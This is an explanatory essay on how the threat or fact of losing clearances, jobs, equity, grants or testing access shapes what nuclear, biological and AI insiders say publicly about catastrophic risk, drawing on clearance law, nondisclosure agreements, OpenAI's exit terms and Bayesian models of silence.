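# How Loss of Access Shapes What Technical Insiders Say About Catastrophic Risk

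## Kinds of access and the ways experts lose them

Much of what the public knows about how nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI could cause a catastrophe comes from the people who work on them. An insider here is a technical expert who knows things about a dangerous technology, through their work, that the public doesn't. Insiders get that knowledge through a permission, a job, funding or the use of a system, and the government or company that provides this access can usually take it back.

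The terms of access differ widely between fields. A physicist at Los Alamos, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, holds a security clearance, a government's permission to see classified information. If the government revokes it, the physicist can no longer do the job and will struggle to find a similar one. A researcher at an AI company may have no clearance. If this researcher joined four months ago and the first shares in the pay package vest (become the employee's own) after six months, resigning today over the company's approach to safety means giving up those shares. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic this way in September 2026.

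Both people may know something about catastrophic risk that outsiders would want to hear. It is unclear whether losing access, or the prospect of losing it, changes what they tell the public and, if so, in which direction.

### Six forms of access

| Form | What it is | Who can withdraw it | What the holder loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security clearance | A government's revocable permission to see classified information | The agency that granted it or, in the US, the president | Classified material, and every job that requires the clearance |
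| Employment | A post in the laboratory, agency or company that does the work | The employer | Salary, colleagues, internal documents, often the clearance too |
| Equity | Shares or similar rights that an employee earns by staying | The company, by dismissing the employee before the shares vest | The unvested shares; vested ones normally stay with the holder |
| Grant | Money for a research project | The funder | Staff, equipment, sometimes the whole line of work |
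| Advisory seat | A place on a committee that counsels a government or company | Whoever made the appointment | Briefings, draft policies, a hearing before decisions |
| Permission to test | An outside evaluator's use of a company's AI system, sometimes before release | The company | The means to repeat a test or examine the next model |

Equity is the only entry in the table that gives an expert no knowledge of the technology. It is included because it puts a financial price on leaving the job that provides that knowledge.

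Security clearances have the most elaborate rules. The Department of Energy decides who gets one for US nuclear weapons work. Its *Personnel Security Hearings* explains that an "access authorization" is what people commonly call a security clearance. The eCFR's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* sets out the federal rules. When the department receives damaging information about a scientist and cannot resolve it, a local security director recommends suspension to a senior official, who has two working days to act. If the official suspends the clearance, the department immediately notifies the scientist, the scientist's employer and any other agency known to have cleared the scientist, so the employer learns of the suspicion before any hearing.

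The scientist can then ask for a hearing before a department attorney who acts as judge. The losing side can appeal to a panel of three headquarters staff, whose decision is final within the department. Officials must resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security", and the judge may not consider how losing the scientist would affect the program. After a final refusal, the scientist must wait at least a year to reapply. The scientist then needs a genuine job offer that requires a clearance, and either new evidence or proof of reform.

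The same regulations forbid officials to use the process to retaliate against someone for speaking or exercising other rights. A scientist who suspects retaliation for a protected disclosure can complain to the department's inspector general, but the complaint does not slow the clearance case. A scientist can also lose access without any decision, because the department stops the procedure if the scientist no longer needs a clearance. It therefore seems that an employer can end a scientist's access by removing the need for it.

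US courts offer limited help with clearance disputes. In April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a former Homeland Security employee's suit over a stalled clearance because a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, restricts judicial review of such matters, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). In December 2025 a lower court found that some review was possible, in a case that the lawyer Mark Zaid brought after President Trump stripped him of his clearance. The court reasoned that judges may not second-guess a prediction about national security but may ask whether the government gave the person any individual process at all, according to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization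 that filed a brief on Zaid's side, lists the government's appeal as argued in May 2026.

Private employers in the US can mostly dismiss people without giving a reason. Government staff have more formal protection, but some have had to sue to use it. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* covers intelligence officers whom the government fired over their diversity-related assignments. They needed a court order just to contest their dismissals internally, and a split appeals panel upheld that order in July 2026.

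Equity usually begins with a "cliff", a minimum period of service before any shares vest. Fortune (2025) put the industry standard at 12 months. Further shares then typically vest in steps over several years, so an employee who has passed the cliff has less to lose, but still something. People who leave with vested shares may also keep a stake in the company's reputation for years if the shares have no public market, because they can't easily sell them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses that its common shares had no public market before the stock market listing it applied for in October 2026.

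Timing matters in a grant dispute because a laboratory with salaries due this month may close before a court ruling can help it. Two appeals court rulings from August 2026 suggest how unsettled a government funder's power is, though neither concerns research grants in particular. Law360's *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact* reports that the court kept a block on the freezing of $20 billion in clean-energy money. Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze* reports that the court lifted a block on a much wider pause in federal funding because the White House budget office had already withdrawn the memo, leaving nothing to decide.

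Fewer legal rules cover advisory seats and permission to test. An official can let a committee term lapse, and a company can leave an evaluator off the list for its next model. Neither has to call this a punishment, and the person affected may never learn whether it was one.

### Fear of loss and actual loss

Fear of losing access can affect everyone who has it before they speak, including the large majority who will never lose it. Actually losing access affects only the few people it happens to, after they have spoken.

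In August 2026 the Pentagon revoked the eligibility of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, to see classified information, and barred him from "any sensitive position". Bedayn and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon revokes former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall’s access to classified information*, reported the official reason, that Kendall had disclosed sensitive information to the press about the new Air Force One. In the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026), Kendall denied disclosing anything classified and accused the administration of habitually retaliating against critics in this way. The case concerned a presidential aircraft rather than catastrophic risk, but Kendall still had a clearance to lose after leaving office, so the end of a job doesn't necessarily end the fear of losing access. His loss was also a warning to other former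 officials with clearances, who had already seen the administration revoke those of 37 current and former national security officials in August 2025.

A rough calculation shows how rare punishments can produce widespread caution. Let *p* be the chance that an insider loses access by speaking out, and *L* the value of that access to them. The expected loss from speaking out is then *p* × *L*. An employee with $1 million in unvested shares who sees a one-in-twenty chance of dismissal faces an expected loss of $50,000, even if the company has never fired anyone for speaking out. People do not decide this way, and much of what they value about their work has no price. But the calculation shows why a short list of known reprisals is weak evidence that nobody is afraid.

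Officials can lose influence as well as money, so they may keep quiet on one issue to ensure that colleagues will listen to them on later ones. Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, called this the "effectiveness trap". Nobody has to threaten these officials, and they may sincerely believe that keeping quiet is responsible.

### What loss does to a speaker

Losing access frees people from some constraints. A former employee needs no supervisor's approval for an interview and can't be fired for giving one. Coxon told Mills that he had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation because he had left before any equity vested. This effect alone should make people franker after they leave.

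Their knowledge also starts to go out of date, at a rate that depends on the field. The basic effects of a nuclear weapon change little in a decade, while an AI researcher's knowledge of a company's unreleased models may be out of date within months. General expertise lasts longer than knowledge of current facts. When Kendall told the New York Times that the time available would not have allowed "all the normal Air Force One modifications", he drew on how such refits usually go, which a former secretary knows well, and did not need to know what had happened to this particular plane.

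Experts can also lose their standing with officials. An official can't lawfully discuss the classified part of a subject with a physicist who has no clearance, even if the official wants to keep consulting them, and an official who doesn't want to has an easy excuse. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, lost his role as a government adviser along with his clearance in 1954. Public fame may partly make up for this, but the public can check less of what it hears than officials can.

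Finally, people who lose one set of incentives tend to acquire another. Hartung (2023) followed the 32 four-star generals and admirals who retired from the US military between June 2018 and July 2023, and found that 26 of them went to work for the arms industry, most often as board members or advisers of small and medium-sized contractors. Hartung counted jobs, not changes in what these officers said in public, but the figure makes it hard to assume that their interests ended at retirement. The new incentives may favor alarm, as when someone has a book to sell or a movement to lead, or reassurance, as when someone sits on a defense contractor's board. An AI researcher who moves to a rival company has a reason to criticize the old one, and Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

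These effects can all occur in one person. A former insider may well be franker and less well informed than before, and have a new employer to please.

### Duties that outlast access

Secrecy is the main duty that continues after insiders lose access. People who sign the US government's agreement on classified information remain bound by it after their clearance ends. Restricted Data, the US legal category for nuclear weapons information, is secret from its creation unless the government declassifies it, even if the person holding it never signed anything. Companies often write nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid revealing specified information, to last beyond employment. If a departing employee has agreed to a nondisparagement clause, it can also forbid criticism after they leave, even criticism based on public facts.

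Other duties generally end when the access does. A former employee no longer has to follow the employer's media policy or carry out and defend its work. A former grant holder owes the funder little beyond final reports, and a former adviser can usually oppose in public the policy their committee was helping to write.

A former weapons physicist can say publicly that the arsenal is dangerously unsafe but is not allowed to reveal the classified fact that led to that view. Without the evidence, the public has to judge the claim by the physicist's reputation.

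Material can also be classified after an insider has published it. James Doyle, a political scientist with 17 years at Los Alamos, published an article calling for the abolition of nuclear arms. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique* (2014) recounts that the laboratory classified the article retroactively and later let Doyle go. A former insider who knows of such a case may reasonably say less than the written rules allow.

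### How to tell whether access made a difference

The simplest comparison is of the same person before and after losing access. Common Dreams (2016) uses the phrase "retirement syndrome" for former national security leaders who turn against the weapons they once managed. William Perry, a former US defense secretary, helped launch the B-2 nuclear bomber and later campaigned against the arsenal, including in a memoir. The Nation (2026) adds the example of Robert McNamara, defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, who late in life called for the elimination, or near elimination, of nuclear weapons.

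These reversals alone are weak evidence that losing access changes what insiders say. McNamara left the Pentagon in 1968 and published that essay in 2005, and in between the Cold War ended and he grew old. Articles describing a syndrome among retired officials also tend to leave out those whose views stayed the same. A change in public statements may reflect a change of mind, or only a new freedom to express an old opinion. A private memo from the person's time in office could show which. If it already contains the later view, access probably kept the person from expressing it publicly.

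Another approach compares similar people with and without access at the same moment, which removes the problem of changing times. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, replied that Coxon was correct. This case refutes the claim that access always silences people. It can't establish how often access does so, because those who resign probably differed from their colleagues before they left. This is a selection effect, a difference between two groups that comes from who joined each rather than from what happened to them afterwards.

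A change in the rules avoids some of this, because it alters the stakes for people who did not choose the change. OpenAI may be an example. According to Fortune, the company cut its vesting cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and moved to abolish it that December, reportedly so that new hires could take risks without fear of being dismissed before they received their first shares. Fortune attributed the change to competition for staff. If OpenAI had instead been responding to public criticism, the comparison would be harder to interpret. An employee four months into the job had to wait another eight months for their first shares under the 12-month cliff, two months under the six-month cliff, and no longer at all without a cliff. If fear of losing those shares kept new staff quiet, they should have become more outspoken after each change.

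Of course, everyone in AI may have become more outspoken over the same period. A researcher would therefore want a second company whose cliff stayed put, and would calculate:

(OpenAI after − OpenAI before) − (other company after − other company before)

where each term is the share of new staff who voiced concerns in public. Anthropic, which by Coxon's account still had a six-month cliff in 2026, might serve, provided that its rule had not changed as well. The numbers would be small, since few people criticize an employer in their first months, and the result would cover only the first block of shares, leaving out the larger sums that vest later.

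## What outsiders can infer from insiders' statements and silence

Outsiders seldom have the data for a comparison like that. They usually have a few public warnings, some resignations and silence from everyone else. They have to guess from these how worried the insiders are and whether the worry is justified.

### Leaving, objecting and staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organization gets worse, its members and customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work.

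A virologist who thinks an experiment at their institute could start a pandemic has the same options, but outsiders see only some of what the virologist does. Insiders raise most objections in meetings and memos that the public never sees. Resignations are easier to see, but people also resign for better pay, and those who leave over a danger may not say so. *OpenAI Exodus* records that William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems far more capable than people, announced his resignation without explaining it and answered "no comment" when asked why.

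Departures can also weaken criticism from within. In Hirschman's example, the parents who care most about the quality of public schools are the first to move their children to private ones, and officials may welcome the drop in complaints. Similarly, if the most worried researchers leave a weapons laboratory or an AI company, the remaining staff will sound more confident even though nobody has changed their mind. A reassuring consensus among current staff is therefore weaker evidence of safety after many resignations. Hirschman did not formally model how the drawbacks of leaving and complaining combine, so his framework is better at describing an expert's options than at predicting which one the expert will choose.

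### Why people who agree may all keep quiet

Experts who stay may also say things in public that they don't believe. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes him defining it as choosing "a public preference that differs from one's private preference".

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the idea to explain why some revolutions surprise even their leaders. In this model each person has a private position *x* and chooses the public position *y* that gives the largest total of

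R(*y*) + N(*y* | *x*)

R is the benefit to the person's reputation, which grows with the number of people who openly take the same position. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when *y* equals *x*. Someone who dislikes the government will therefore stay outwardly loyal while few others object, and will switch once enough others do. The number needed varies from person to person.

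Suppose ten engineers all privately think a system is dangerous. The first will speak alone, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. But if the first engineer takes out a mortgage and decides to wait for someone else to go first, nobody speaks. An outsider would see unanimous alarm in the first case and unanimous calm in the second, even though the engineers' opinion of the system is the same in both.

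The engineers may misjudge each other too. Kuran describes a CIA study that judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure 16 months before the monarchy fell. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the movement he led against the Shah would succeed. In *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, Loury applies similar reasoning to academic life and argues that candor may not be worthwhile even when everyone is sincere.

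Kuran's model fits a large agency better than a small laboratory. It assumes that people ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is so small, but if only ten people understand a flaw, one of them might get it fixed by speaking. The model is also hard to test in advance. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran told Mounk that nobody can know beforehand which event will start a cascade. Many others had set themselves on fire, he said, before the Tunisian street vendor whose protest set off the Arab Spring. The theory alone can't disprove a claim that a calm-looking laboratory is full of secret dissenters.

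### How much ten silent insiders should reassure anyone

Logic textbooks often list the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. Someone making this argument infers that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false. Stephens agrees that the argument can't deliver certainty but asks what happens when the evidence is probabilistic. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that some versions are legitimate in that case and that the textbook examples are merely weak. Silence about a danger is good evidence of safety only if people who saw the danger would probably have spoken.

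Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a technology is seriously dangerous. Ten insiders examine the technology independently. Each has a 0.6 chance of seeing danger if the danger is real and a 0.1 chance if it isn't. Insiders who see danger speak publicly with probability *s*, and those who see none say nothing.

Each insider then stays silent with probability 1 − 0.6*s* if the danger is real and 1 − 0.1*s* if it isn't. Because the ten are independent, the probability that all of them stay silent is that number multiplied by itself ten times. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

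P(danger | all silent) = 0.3 × (1 − 0.6*s*)¹⁰ ÷ [0.3 × (1 − 0.6*s*)¹⁰ + 0.7 × (1 − 0.1*s*)¹⁰]

| Step | They speak half the time (*s* = 0.5) | They speak one time in twenty (*s* = 0.05) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One insider silent, danger real | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 |
| One insider silent, no danger | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 1 − 0.005 = 0.995 |
| All ten silent, danger real | 0.70¹⁰ = 0.028 | 0.97¹⁰ = 0.737 |
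| All ten silent, no danger | 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599 | 0.995¹⁰ = 0.951 |
| Revised estimate of danger | 0.0085 ÷ (0.0085 + 0.4191) = about 2% | 0.221 ÷ (0.221 + 0.666) = about 25% |

The insiders are equally good at seeing danger in both columns. An outsider who assumes they speak half the time, when they actually speak one time in twenty, will reach an estimate less than a tenth of the correct one.

### When one cause silences everyone

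The calculation multiplies ten probabilities, which is valid only if each insider's silence is independent of the others'. Historians face the same problem when several ancient writers fail to mention an event. *The Argument from Silence, Part 2* (2012), a discussion of the story of Jesus's empty tomb, handles it with the chain rule of probability, multiplying the probability that the first source is silent by the probability that the second is silent given that the first was, and so on. If a shared contract explains the first insider's silence, the second's was almost certain anyway and adds very little evidence.

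If there is a 10% chance, whether or not the danger is real, that a contract gags all ten insiders, and they otherwise speak half as often, the probability of total silence becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.028 = 0.125 if the danger is real and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.599 = 0.639 if it isn't. Total silence then leaves the estimated probability of real danger at about 8% instead of 2%.

With a hundred silent insiders, the estimate goes back up to 29%, almost where it started. If all hundred were free to speak, at least one would almost certainly have raised a false alarm even if the technology were safe. Their total silence is therefore good evidence that they are gagged, and gagged insiders would be silent whether or not the technology were safe.

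Silence can be a bad sign if organizations with something to hide are more likely to gag their insiders. If the chance of a gag is 50% when the danger is real and 10% when it isn't, silence from a hundred insiders raises the estimated chance of danger from 30% to 67%. But outsiders need separate evidence about the gag to draw this inference. Otherwise they would count both speech and silence as evidence of danger, and nothing could count against it.

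Shared fear or a shared culture can keep insiders silent, just as a contract can. Daniel Ellsberg was a defense analyst who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, he argued that national security agencies and their contractors see less whistleblowing than other departments or private corporations, even though their concealed mistakes can be more catastrophic. He thought the mystique of secrecy restrained people beyond what the formal rules required. He was judging from experience and not from a count of cases, but if he is right, outsiders should be most cautious about treating silence as reassuring in the fields where mistakes would be worst.

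Insiders may also rely on the same evidence. If all ten rely on a single test, with the same 0.6 chance of a bad result when the danger is real and 0.1 when it is not, their silence lowers the estimate only to 16%, even if each would speak half the time after a bad result.

Some proposals try to make silence easier to interpret. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* borrows an idea from internet companies, some of which published statements that they had never had to hand over client data. A company that later received a secret order could delete the statement without breaking the law, and its customers would notice. Former employees could likewise state publicly that no contract stops them from criticizing the company. This would help outsiders tell people who are free to speak from people who may not be, though someone with no such contract may still be afraid to speak. A commenter on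 the same post recalled another idea, in which AI companies would mark certain public statements and let employees anonymously attach corrections. If employees trusted the anonymity, the absence of corrections would be fairly good evidence that a marked statement was accurate.

### One warning among ten people or among thousands

Group size also affects how much outsiders can learn from a warning. In the earlier example of independent insiders who speak one time in twenty, the chance that at least one of ten speaks is 26% if the danger is real and 5% if it isn't, so hearing a warning raises the estimated probability of danger from 30% to about 70%. With a thousand insiders, the chance is almost 100% if the danger is real and 99% if it isn't, so learning that someone has spoken leaves the estimate at 30%.

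At these rates, about 30 of the thousand would speak if the danger were real and about five if it weren't. An outsider who knows that exactly one spoke therefore has evidence that the danger isn't real, unless something is silencing the others.

However, the relevant group for judging a warning is often smaller than the whole organization. A company may employ thousands of people, of whom only a dozen have seen the results of a particular test. If one of them warns about that test, the relevant group is those twelve. It may be everyone at the company if an accountant there repeats a general worry about the technology. When a warning comes with a document that outsiders can check, they can judge the document directly and needn't rely much on the size of the group.

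### What giving up money proves

People tend to believe a warning more readily when the person giving it has given something up to do so. Economists call this costly signaling. An action is credible evidence of a quality if it would be worthwhile only for someone who has that quality. An applicant who finished a hard degree while working full time has given an employer better evidence of diligence than one who promises to work hard, because a lazy person would have found the degree much harder to finish.

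Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would usually have little reason to do it. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, Daniel Kokotajlo gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing a nondisparagement agreement, so he very probably meant what he said about OpenAI. The evidence is weaker if speaking also brings rewards, because they could make the sacrifice worthwhile even for an insincere person.

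But a sincere person can be wrong. In the worked example, an insider who sincerely believes there is danger is right 72% of the time (0.3 × 0.6 ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1)). If an outsider thinks there is an even chance that the insider is sincere, and an insincere warning carries no information, the warning raises the outsider's estimate from 30% to 51%, halfway to 72%. If the insider then gives up a fortune and removes all doubt about their sincerity, the estimate rises to 72%. Giving up a second fortune would not raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about the insider's judgment. People have given up their property and their lives for incompatible religions, which can't all be true.

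Someone who keeps the money may still be sincere. Colleagues who share the worry may stay because they think they can reduce the danger from inside.

### Insiders who believe their own reassurance

Insiders may also stay silent because they have persuaded themselves that there is no danger, rather than because they know of one and have decided not to mention it. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to scrutinize evidence less when it supports a conclusion one would like to be true, and people whose salary, shares and life's work depend on a technology have plenty of reasons to want it to be safe.

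The US housing crash offers an unusual way to distinguish insiders who didn't see a danger from those who hid what they knew, because people who knew that house prices were about to collapse could have protected their own money. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied the personal home purchases and sales of midlevel managers who worked in packaging loans into securities. On average, these managers neither timed the market nor showed caution in 2004–2006. Kling, in *Knowledge vs. Incentives*, quotes the finding that they increased their exposure during the boom by buying second homes and trading up to more expensive ones, and that their home investments did significantly worse overall. This suggests that most of them did not foresee the crash.

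In *Distorted beliefs and financial sector*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong connect the result with theories of wishful thinking and groupthink. The managers' home purchases are strong evidence that their optimism was sincere, but weaker evidence that their jobs caused it, since people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to enter the business. The study covers midlevel managers, and executives with a wider view may have known more.

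The same test is harder to apply to AI companies. An OpenAI shareholder who commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* wrote that opportunities to sell shares came only occasionally. Keeping shares is therefore weak evidence of confidence in a company's conduct, because an insider who is worried and wants to sell may have to wait.

Outsiders can't distinguish self-censorship from motivated reasoning by silence alone. Suppose wishful thinking leads insiders to dismiss nine in ten of the dangers they would otherwise see, and they speak about the rest half the time. Outsiders then hear one warning for every twenty they should have heard, and the revised estimate is again 25%. The remedies differ, though. Anonymity or legal protection should bring out people who are hiding their worries, and many of them should speak soon after leaving. These measures will do little for people who sincerely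 see no problem. Someone without their stake in the answer needs to look at the same evidence, and they may never change their minds.

### What Ellsberg told Kissinger

Access itself may lead even an insider with no money at stake to judge badly. In late 1968 Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter the government for the first time, asked Ellsberg for advice on Vietnam. Ellsberg, who had worked on the war for the Pentagon and the research organization RAND, also warned him about secrets. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from Ellsberg's memoir.

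Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would soon receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances above top secret. He would first feel exhilarated, then foolish for having written about these subjects without the information. After about two weeks, he would start to think that everyone without the clearances was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn that secret information is often inaccurate and can mislead a reader as badly as a newspaper can. In the meantime, Ellsberg warned, he could become "something like a moron". He would find it very hard to learn from people without clearances, because he would keep wondering what they would say if they knew what he knew, and eventually he would stop listening. He would also have to lie to them about what he knew, so he would start to think mainly about what he wanted them to believe.

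This is Ellsberg's own account, from a memoir published decades after he gave the advice, when he had become a famous opponent of government secrecy. He said he had seen the effect in himself as well as in superiors and colleagues, but the story doesn't show how common it is.

If Ellsberg was broadly right, outsiders should be wary of an official who says critics would agree if they had seen the secret evidence, because the official may already have stopped listening to them. The same caution applies to insiders who raise alarms, since they have read the same files and may be just as cut off from outside views. How much this matters depends on the question. A weapons physicist with a clearance is much better placed than an outsider to say whether a warhead could go off in a fire. But a historian who has never held a clearance may know more about whether a foreign government would believe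 a nuclear threat, and the physicist may be out of the habit of listening to people without clearances.

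## What clearances, contracts and equity terms forbid

To find out what they may say, insiders usually have to start with a document they signed, often years earlier and sometimes in a hurry. The US government forbids clearance holders from revealing certain facts but leaves them free to voice opinions, while some AI companies have used contracts that forbid critical opinions.

| Terms | What they forbid | For how long | Penalty |
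| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US classified information agreement (SF-312) | Revealing classified information | Life, unless the government gives a written release | Loss of clearance, job and any earnings from the disclosure; prison if it is also a crime |
| Atomic Energy Act | Revealing Restricted Data, whether or not the person signed anything | Until the government declassifies the data | Fines or prison, up to a life sentence for intent to harm the US |
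| OpenAI exit agreement, until May 2024 | Criticizing OpenAI or mentioning the agreement | Life | Loss of vested equity |
| Google DeepMind contract for some UK staff | Criticizing Google | Life | Dismissal or a lawsuit, though Google says it does not enforce the clause after staff leave |

### The form that clearance holders sign

People must sign Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement, before they can see US classified information. Aftergood (2013), in *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*, put the number of people with clearances at nearly five million. Signers can't negotiate the wording. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, tells agencies to reject any copy that a signer has altered. According to ISOO's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*, people who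 refuse to sign are denied access and may lose their jobs because of it.

Under the U.S. Government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*, signers promise never to give classified information to anyone who lacks authorization. The promise covers spoken and written information, whether or not it is marked classified, and material that officials are still deciding whether to classify. Signers who are unsure whether something is classified must ask an official before disclosing it. These obligations last for life unless the government releases the signer in writing. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) reasons that a disclosure does the same damage whether or not the person making it still has a clearance.

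If a signer breaks the promise, the government can revoke their clearance and dismiss them. It can also ask a court to block publication, sue for damages and take any earnings from the breach, which signers assign to the government in advance. Separately, it can prosecute the signer, and several of the criminal laws listed in the form carry up to ten years in prison. The government can't dismiss a physicist who works for a private contractor, but it can bar the contractor from using that physicist on classified projects and may cancel the contract, which gives the contractor its own reasons to keep the physicist quiet.

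The form preserves the right to report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to an inspector general, and the right to communicate with Congress. Signers can also challenge a classification they think is improper, and the rules forbid officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. But all of these options involve going to other officials. ISOO reads the whistleblower statute as giving no protection to a signer who takes classified evidence of a danger to the press.

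The form doesn't stop signers from criticizing the government or calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons on television. They are liable only if they knew, or should have known, that what they revealed was classified or under review. By that standard, an author doesn't break the agreement by publishing an article that officials later decide to classify. James Doyle lost his job at Los Alamos after publishing such an article, so complying with the form doesn't guarantee that an insider keeps access.

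### Why clearance holders can't correct the newspapers

Classified information stays classified after it appears in print. According to ISOO, a signer who recognizes a secret in a newspaper may quote the article in the abstract but may not confirm that it is accurate, because confirming it would itself be an unauthorized disclosure.

This rule also makes it hard to correct errors. Suppose a newspaper reports two flaws in a warhead, one real and one imaginary. If a weapons physicist denies the imaginary flaw and declines to comment on the other, any careful reader will conclude that the other is real. The physicist can avoid this only by refusing to comment on either flaw, and on articles that are entirely wrong. Otherwise, readers would take a refusal as confirmation.

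The people best qualified to correct a public mistake about nuclear weapons are therefore often forbidden to, whether the mistake overstates or understates the danger. When no current weapons scientist disputes an alarming article, that is only weak evidence that the article is right.

### Submitting a manuscript for review

Many former officials have to let the government read their writing before anyone else does, a requirement called prepublication review. ISOO states that the SF-312 contains no such requirement, but encourages worried authors to submit their work voluntarily.

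The duty comes from other agreements, including the one for sensitive compartmented information, a category of closely held intelligence. According to a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, signers agree not to show a submitted manuscript to anyone who lacks the right clearance until they receive written permission, and they give up any earnings from an unauthorized disclosure.

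Authors can lose those earnings even if they reveal no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still ordered Snepp to hand over the profits because he had broken his promise to submit the manuscript.

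Review gives authors some security, since an approved text is much less likely to get them into trouble. But review takes time, and delay matters more for a warning than for a memoir. An official who wants to object to a policy the government will settle next month may get permission only after the decision.

### Secrets that bind people who never signed

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes Restricted Data secret from its creation. The category covers all data on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of special nuclear material and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), a lawyer's column on this theory, stresses that the government needn't show that anyone classified the information, leaked it or took it from a government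 file.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the penalty for disclosing Restricted Data depends on the speaker's state of mind. Someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can receive a life sentence. The maximum is ten years if the person only had reason to believe the disclosure would do so. A separate section of the act covers current and former government staff and contractors who knowingly pass Restricted Data to someone not authorized to receive it. That section requires no expectation of harm and sets a fine of up to $12,500.

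The government tested this theory in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no clearance, had worked out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works and written an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The magazine wanted to show that official secrecy was futile and bad for public debate. On March 9 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication, and on March 28 he issued a preliminary injunction, explaining his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979).

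Morland and the magazine argued that anyone diligent could find the same material in public sources. The government replied that some of it had never been public, and that even public facts could become dangerous, and subject to censorship, when combined. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, swore that the main design ideas were not in the public literature. Theodore Postol submitted an affidavit for the magazine that drew on an article Bethe had written about the hydrogen bomb.

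Judge Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends, at a time when only five countries had the weapon. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which a later court could repair, while wrongly allowing it could result in "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He saw no reason why citizens needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

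That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the magazine's point was about secrecy itself, and it is hard to show that a secret is easy to discover without revealing it. Warren's comparison of risks also has no obvious limit, since almost any restriction looks reasonable next to annihilation, however unlikely the article was to cause it.

Four scientists at Argonne, another government laboratory, wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that officials had effectively confirmed Morland's design by fighting so hard in court to suppress it. The Department of Energy then classified their letter.

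The courts never fully tested the doctrine. In September 1979 a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that described much of the same design. The government dropped its case once others had published the information, and *The Progressive* ran the article that November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The entry for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the court dismissed the appeal on October 1. A nuclear expert who has never held a clearance therefore can't be sure how far the act limits what they may publish from open sources.

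### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms on which people left OpenAI. Staff there held "profit participation units" rather than ordinary shares. These units entitled them to part of the company's future profits and vested over time. Many people had vested units worth millions of dollars.

OpenAI sent departing employees a letter saying they had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep the units they had already earned. The release contained a lifetime nondisparagement clause, and employees could not tell anyone that the agreement existed. In two cases that Piper examined, the employee had only seven days to sign, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer.

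OpenAI kept leverage over former staff even after they signed. Its documents also gave it the power to exclude them from tender offers, the occasional organized sales in which holders could sell their units. A former employee who had signed and later considered speaking to a journalist therefore risked keeping the units but having no way to sell them.

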